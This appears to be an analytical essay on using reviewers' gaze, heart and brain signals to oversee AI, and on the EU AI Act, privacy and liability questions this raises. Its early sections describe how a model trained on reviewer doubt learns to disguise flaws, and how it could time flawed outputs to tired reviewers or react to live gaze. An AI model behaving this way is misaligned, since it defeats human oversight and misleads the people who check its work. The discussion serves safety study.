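If a developer lowers the reward whenever an output makes reviewers show doubt, training will make such outputs less common. The model can avoid the penalty by removing a flaw or by presenting it so convincingly that reviewers show no doubt. Both earn the same reward, because the sensor measures the reviewer's reaction rather than whether the output is correct.

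The table gives an invented example with 1,000 outputs. Of the 60 flaws that originally raised doubt, training corrects 20 and disguises 34.

| Outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, raise doubt | 60 | 6 |
| Flawed, raise no doubt | 40 | 74 |
| Sound, raise doubt | 90 | 9 |
| Sound, raise no doubt | 810 | 911 |

The number of flaws has fallen from 100 to 80, which the developer might see as a success, but the doubt signal now detects 7.5 per cent of them, down from 60 per cent. An output that raises no doubt is also less trustworthy than before, because its chance of being flawed has risen from 4.7 to 7.5 per cent.

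How bad this gets depends on whether it is easier for the model to correct flaws or to disguise them. If reviewers can run a decisive test, correcting the flaw may be the only reliable way to satisfy them. But scalable oversight is meant for tasks that are too hard for reviewers to check, where disguising the flaw may satisfy them just as well.

Ordinary approval has the same weakness. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable human feedback can reward misleading or flattering outputs. A bodily signal is appealing because it might reveal problems that approval misses, but training on the signal removes that advantage.

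Whether the signal is predicted or measured also matters. A model trained against GazeReward's fixed gaze predictor could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes without affecting real readers. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) needs fresh mouse and eye data from users in every round of training. That makes a faulty predictor less of a problem, but the model would then learn directly from what puts real people at ease.

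Training on gaze does not always reward a model for keeping people free of doubt. *EyeMulator* (2025) used eye movements from 27 programmers to teach models which parts of code people attend to. A model trained this way might copy the programmers' unhelpful reading habits, but it isn't rewarded for making them feel comfortable.

### Keeping the signals for evaluation

A developer could record reviewers' signals only when evaluating a finished model and never use them in the reward. This removes the direct incentive for the model to suppress reviewers' doubt. But people tend to reject outputs they doubt, so ordinary training on approval would still push the model, less directly, towards outputs that don't alarm reviewers.

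Repeated evaluation can also become a form of training. Suppose one flawed model in 20 happens to raise little doubt and so passes the test. If a developer discards every model that fails and trains another, there is a 64 per cent chance that a flawed model passes within 20 independent attempts, even though no model was rewarded based on the signals.

The signals would be more useful alongside questions with known answers. If reviewers show less doubt with each new version of a model but still miss the same share of its errors, the model may be getting more convincing without getting more accurate. Less doubt alone would not show this, because doubt would also fall if the outputs were improving.

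A more serious worry is a model that has access to information about its overseer's state. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of flaws when rested and 30 per cent when tired, and is tired half the time. The reviewer would catch 45 per cent of flawed outputs if they were spread evenly over the day, but only 30 per cent if the model produced them all during tired periods. The model could learn this pattern by trial and error, without intending to deceive, if training rewards approval and tired reviewers approve more.

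Gaze could also reveal which way a reviewer is leaning. In the image experiment, people's eyes moved towards their eventual choice about a second before they pressed the key. A model with live access to this signal could add a reassuring sentence before the reviewer decided. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that others could covertly infer people's preferences from their gaze and manipulate them. Sending the signals to a separate program instead of the model would reduce this risk, but the model might still infer tiredness from the time of day or from short, careless replies.

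### Cheaper ways to learn the same thing

Planting errors in the work that reviewers check directly measures how often they miss flaws, while the signals give only indirect evidence of this. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues are similar, because the researchers knew the answers and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Measuring with planted errors also doesn't depend on how reviewers feel, so a model can't spoil the measurement by putting them at ease.

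The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes. If the model's errors get subtler and the planted ones don't, the test will overestimate how many real flaws reviewers catch. A developer could reduce this problem by planting genuine errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later. Planted errors also can't show whether a particular new output is flawed.

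Response times and confidence ratings can be linked to particular outputs and cost almost nothing to collect. In the image experiment, response time was almost as good a measure of uncertainty as gaze. But neither response times nor confidence ratings will help much when a reviewer gives a wrong answer quickly and confidently.

An AI critic examines the output rather than the reviewer, so it can find a mistake that no reviewer reacted to. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. A critic may also miss the same mistakes as the model it checks, and developers who train a model to pass the critic's checks would face the same problem of disguised flaws. Unlike a doubt signal, though, a critic can produce an objection that a person or another program can check against the evidence.

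## What does monitoring cost the overseer, and is it lawful?

An employer who records reviewers' eye movements, heartbeats or brain activity can learn much more about them than whether they are tired or have missed an error. In the EU, employers may generally use AI to detect fatigue, but not to infer emotions at work unless they have a medical or safety reason. This restriction probably rules out confusion and suspicion detectors for most people who review AI outputs.

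### What the recordings give away

A sensor inevitably records more than the state an employer is interested in. A heart recording that shows effort may also show an irregular heartbeat that the reviewer doesn't know about. If an eyelid camera shows that someone is drowsy every morning, the cause could be a sleep disorder, a new baby or a second job.

Gaze reveals people's interests as well as their attention. In the image-comparison experiment, it helped to predict which picture people preferred. Danry and colleagues cite research in which observers who saw a replay of someone's gaze could judge that person's choice of answer, performance and confidence better than chance. Selim and colleagues list other work that used gaze to estimate stress, mental workload and emotions. An employer who collected gaze data to find skipped checks could later search the same data for signs of stress. The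 estimates would often be wrong, but an employer who wrongly believed that someone couldn't cope could still deny them a promotion.

Removing names from the files offers limited protection. Brookshire and colleagues' neural network apparently learned to recognise people from their EEG. Anyone with a second, labelled recording of a reviewer might be able to work out which unnamed file is that reviewer's.

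Others besides the employer may see the data. Danry and colleagues' reading assistant sent pictures of whatever was in front of the wearer to an OpenAI model over the internet. Participants had agreed to this for an experiment. At work, the pictures could include confidential documents, private messages and colleagues who had not consented.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, legislators had serious doubts about the science and feared that the imbalance of power at work could lead to unfair treatment.

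The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly and says that employers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. It limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, but counts eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and typing rhythm as biometric. The ban therefore covers an AI that judges people's mood from how they type, but not one that judges it from the words they write. "Workplace" includes virtual workplaces, contractors and job applicants, so the ban should protect the freelancers whom AI developers hire to compare outputs.

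Recital 18 of the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, so systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers, for example, don't count as emotion recognition. Software may also record that an employee is smiling, but inferring that the employee is happy is emotion recognition.

The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, not theft or fraud. The employer must have an explicit need, must consider whether something less intrusive would work, and may not reuse the data for another purpose. General stress monitoring and burnout detection don't qualify. The Commission would let an employer measure anxiety or boredom only where these states create a specific danger, for example when someone operates dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer could not use the readings to assess performance.

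A reviewer who approves faulty billing code puts money at risk rather than lives, so the exception wouldn't apply. It might apply to someone who checks medication doses suggested by an AI, but their employer would still have to show that less intrusive methods weren't enough. That would be difficult, because planted errors, activity logs and second reviewers are available, and the sensors aren't very accurate.

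The guidelines also let employers use emotion recognition for personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the working relationship. However, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), an article on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the Act itself contains no such exemption. An employer who relied on the exemption would therefore be taking a risk.

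The 2026 amendments, made by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the ban in Article 5(1)(f) unchanged. Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had found no immediate need to extend the ban to other areas, such as migration.

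It is less clear how strictly authorities will enforce the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. The prohibitions became enforceable in August 2025 according to the Forum, or in August 2026 according to the Commission's 2026 report, and both dates have passed.

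### Four detectors for AI reviewers

A fatigue alarm that tracks eyelid closure has the strongest legal position, because tiredness is a physical state. The employer wouldn't need the safety exception and could use it in an office as well as a truck. But a bored reviewer can look much like a tired one, and the European Commission says employers generally may not measure boredom. A supplier who sold the same camera as a boredom detector would probably be breaking the law.

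A workload meter is harder to classify, because mental workload is neither an emotion nor clearly a physical state. A meter that estimated only how much of a person's capacity a task uses would probably be lawful. But workload and stress often rise together, and the Commission's objection to stress monitoring would apply to a display that read "stressed". Regulators may also apply the ban more widely than its wording suggests. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of banned emotion recognition, although most people wouldn't call attention an emotion.

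A confusion detector probably falls under the ban. Recital 18 doesn't list confusion among its emotions, but it does list surprise and embarrassment, and the Commission says the list isn't exhaustive. An employer could keep the useful part of the detector by recording reviewers' behaviour without inferring their emotions. Under the guidelines, a university may use eye tracking to see where students look during an online exam, but not to detect whether they are anxious. By the same reasoning, software could report that a reviewer went back to line 40 three times, as long as it didn't label the reviewer as confused.

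Whether a suspicion detector is lawful at work depends partly on whether the Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reads the ban more narrowly, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. It also says, incorrectly, that Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions. The recital refers to systems that infer "emotions or intentions", although its sentence calling for the ban mentions only emotional states.

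The dispute would matter most for a detector that predicted whether a reviewer was about to reject an output. Suspicion differs because it concerns what someone else may intend. It combines uncertainty with a sense of possible harm, so it probably counts as an emotion under the Commission's broad reading.

An emotion detector that qualified for the safety exception would still be a high-risk system, and the employer would have to tell workers about it. The Act also classes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour as high-risk. That could include an alarm that sends a tired reviewer's approvals to a colleague, even though it infers no emotion. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

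The rules are looser outside work. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft Commission guidelines classify smartwatch AI that detects feelings from heart rate as high-risk rather than banned. A reviewer could therefore buy such a watch for personal use, but an employer generally couldn't use it to monitor the reviewer.

### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

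Article 5 restricts what employers may infer about overseers. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article does not require anyone to measure whether a particular overseer is relying on the system too much.

The two articles conflict less than they might seem to, because automation bias shows in behaviour, which an employer can record without inferring an emotion. For example, a log could show that a reviewer accepted 50 recommendations in a row without opening the evidence.

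Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the coding experiment, some participants trusted the automatic checks despite being told about their limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A supplier's warning about automation bias doesn't change how many outputs an employer requires a reviewer to check in an hour.

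The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14's wording, but its requirements don't apply until the high-risk rules do. The amendments also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### Data protection and US state law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even where the AI Act's ban does not. It requires employers to have a legal basis for recording reviewers, collect only the data their purpose requires, and give reviewers access to their own data. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because employees who fear the consequences of refusing can't consent freely.

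The GDPR gives special protection to health data, but to biometric data only when it is used to identify a person. It doesn't list emotion data as a special category. A gaze recording that an employer uses to estimate workload may therefore have less protection than a fingerprint used to unlock a door.

The United States has no equivalent national law, and state laws vary. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, iris scans or scans of face geometry, and people can sue companies that don't. Gaze direction and heart rhythm aren't on that list, but the law might cover an eye tracker that maps the reviewer's face. California's privacy law protects employees as well as customers and classifies neural data, such as EEG, as sensitive.

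### How people respond to monitoring

The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work and affect productivity. It could also distort the measurements, because if a sensor makes reviewers nervous, their hearts may beat faster, and a workload meter would partly measure the effect of the sensor.

Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about how many employees would refuse monitoring, because their participants volunteered. Danry and colleagues gave each participant a $50 gift card for a session that lasted 51 minutes on average. An employee who objects to a sensor may have to choose between wearing it every day and losing the job.

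People who accept monitoring may change how they work. Some drivers have learned to satisfy attention monitors without paying more attention, and reviewers could do the same by scrolling slowly through code they aren't reading. If an employer penalised signs of doubt, reviewers might avoid rereading passages that puzzled them and miss errors as a result.

Supporters of monitoring can point out that pilots and drivers already accept some of it for safety. Pilots work with a cockpit voice recorder running, and most of the truck drivers in Blanco and colleagues' study kept relying on their drowsiness alarm.

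This is a good argument for fatigue alarms in vehicles, where falling asleep can kill the driver and other people within seconds. It is much weaker for measuring a reviewer's confusion or trust, because the danger is usually smaller and the detectors are less accurate. Pilots also have some protection against misuse of the recordings, because the US aviation regulator's rules prevent it from using cockpit voice recordings to fine them or take away their licences.

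### Who gets the blame

A record of inattention could make it easier to blame the reviewer when an AI fails. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the car's camera recorded the operator's inattention but not Uber's failures of supervision. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

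Most cases would be less clear. Suppose reviewers skim 30 per cent of the outputs they approve, and some flaws are so subtle that careful readers miss them as often as skimmers. An investigator would find a recording of skimming in 30 per cent of those misses, and might blame the reviewer even though careful reading wouldn't have helped. To judge whether the skimming mattered, the investigator needs to know how often attentive reviewers catch the same flaw. Almost nobody fixed the timetable bug in the coding experiment, so a recording of one participant looking away would do little to explain why that participant didn't fix it.

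Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Gaze recordings could reinforce this illusion because they capture a reviewer's lapses but not the deadline that led to them. The recordings could also help reviewers prove that they read everything carefully, or that their employer ignored repeated signs of overload, but only if the employer has kept the recordings and has to hand them over.

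### What safeguards would change

Processing the data on the device would greatly reduce what other people could learn from it. A camera could measure eyelid closure, sound an alarm and delete the images immediately, so the employer couldn't search them for signs of illness. The images also couldn't be used later as evidence for or against the reviewer. Local processing wouldn't make a banned detector legal, because the AI Act bans the inference itself, regardless of where the data is processed.

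A rule against using the readings to discipline reviewers would give them less reason to hide tiredness or doubt. It would also protect them from the detector's mistakes. If only 2 per cent of alarms are right, as in the earlier worked example, a manager who disciplined reviewers for setting off alarms would nearly always be punishing someone who had approved a sound output.

Such a rule is hard to enforce if managers can see the readings. A manager who knows someone is often tired may remember it when deciding on promotions, so it would be safer to show fatigue alerts only to the reviewer. A court might also order the employer to hand over stored recordings, regardless of its policy.

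A developer who wants to improve the AI or its interface doesn't need individual readings. Combined data could show which outputs people tend to skip without showing who skipped them. This works better with 200 reviewers than with three, because in a small team a manager could probably guess who it was.
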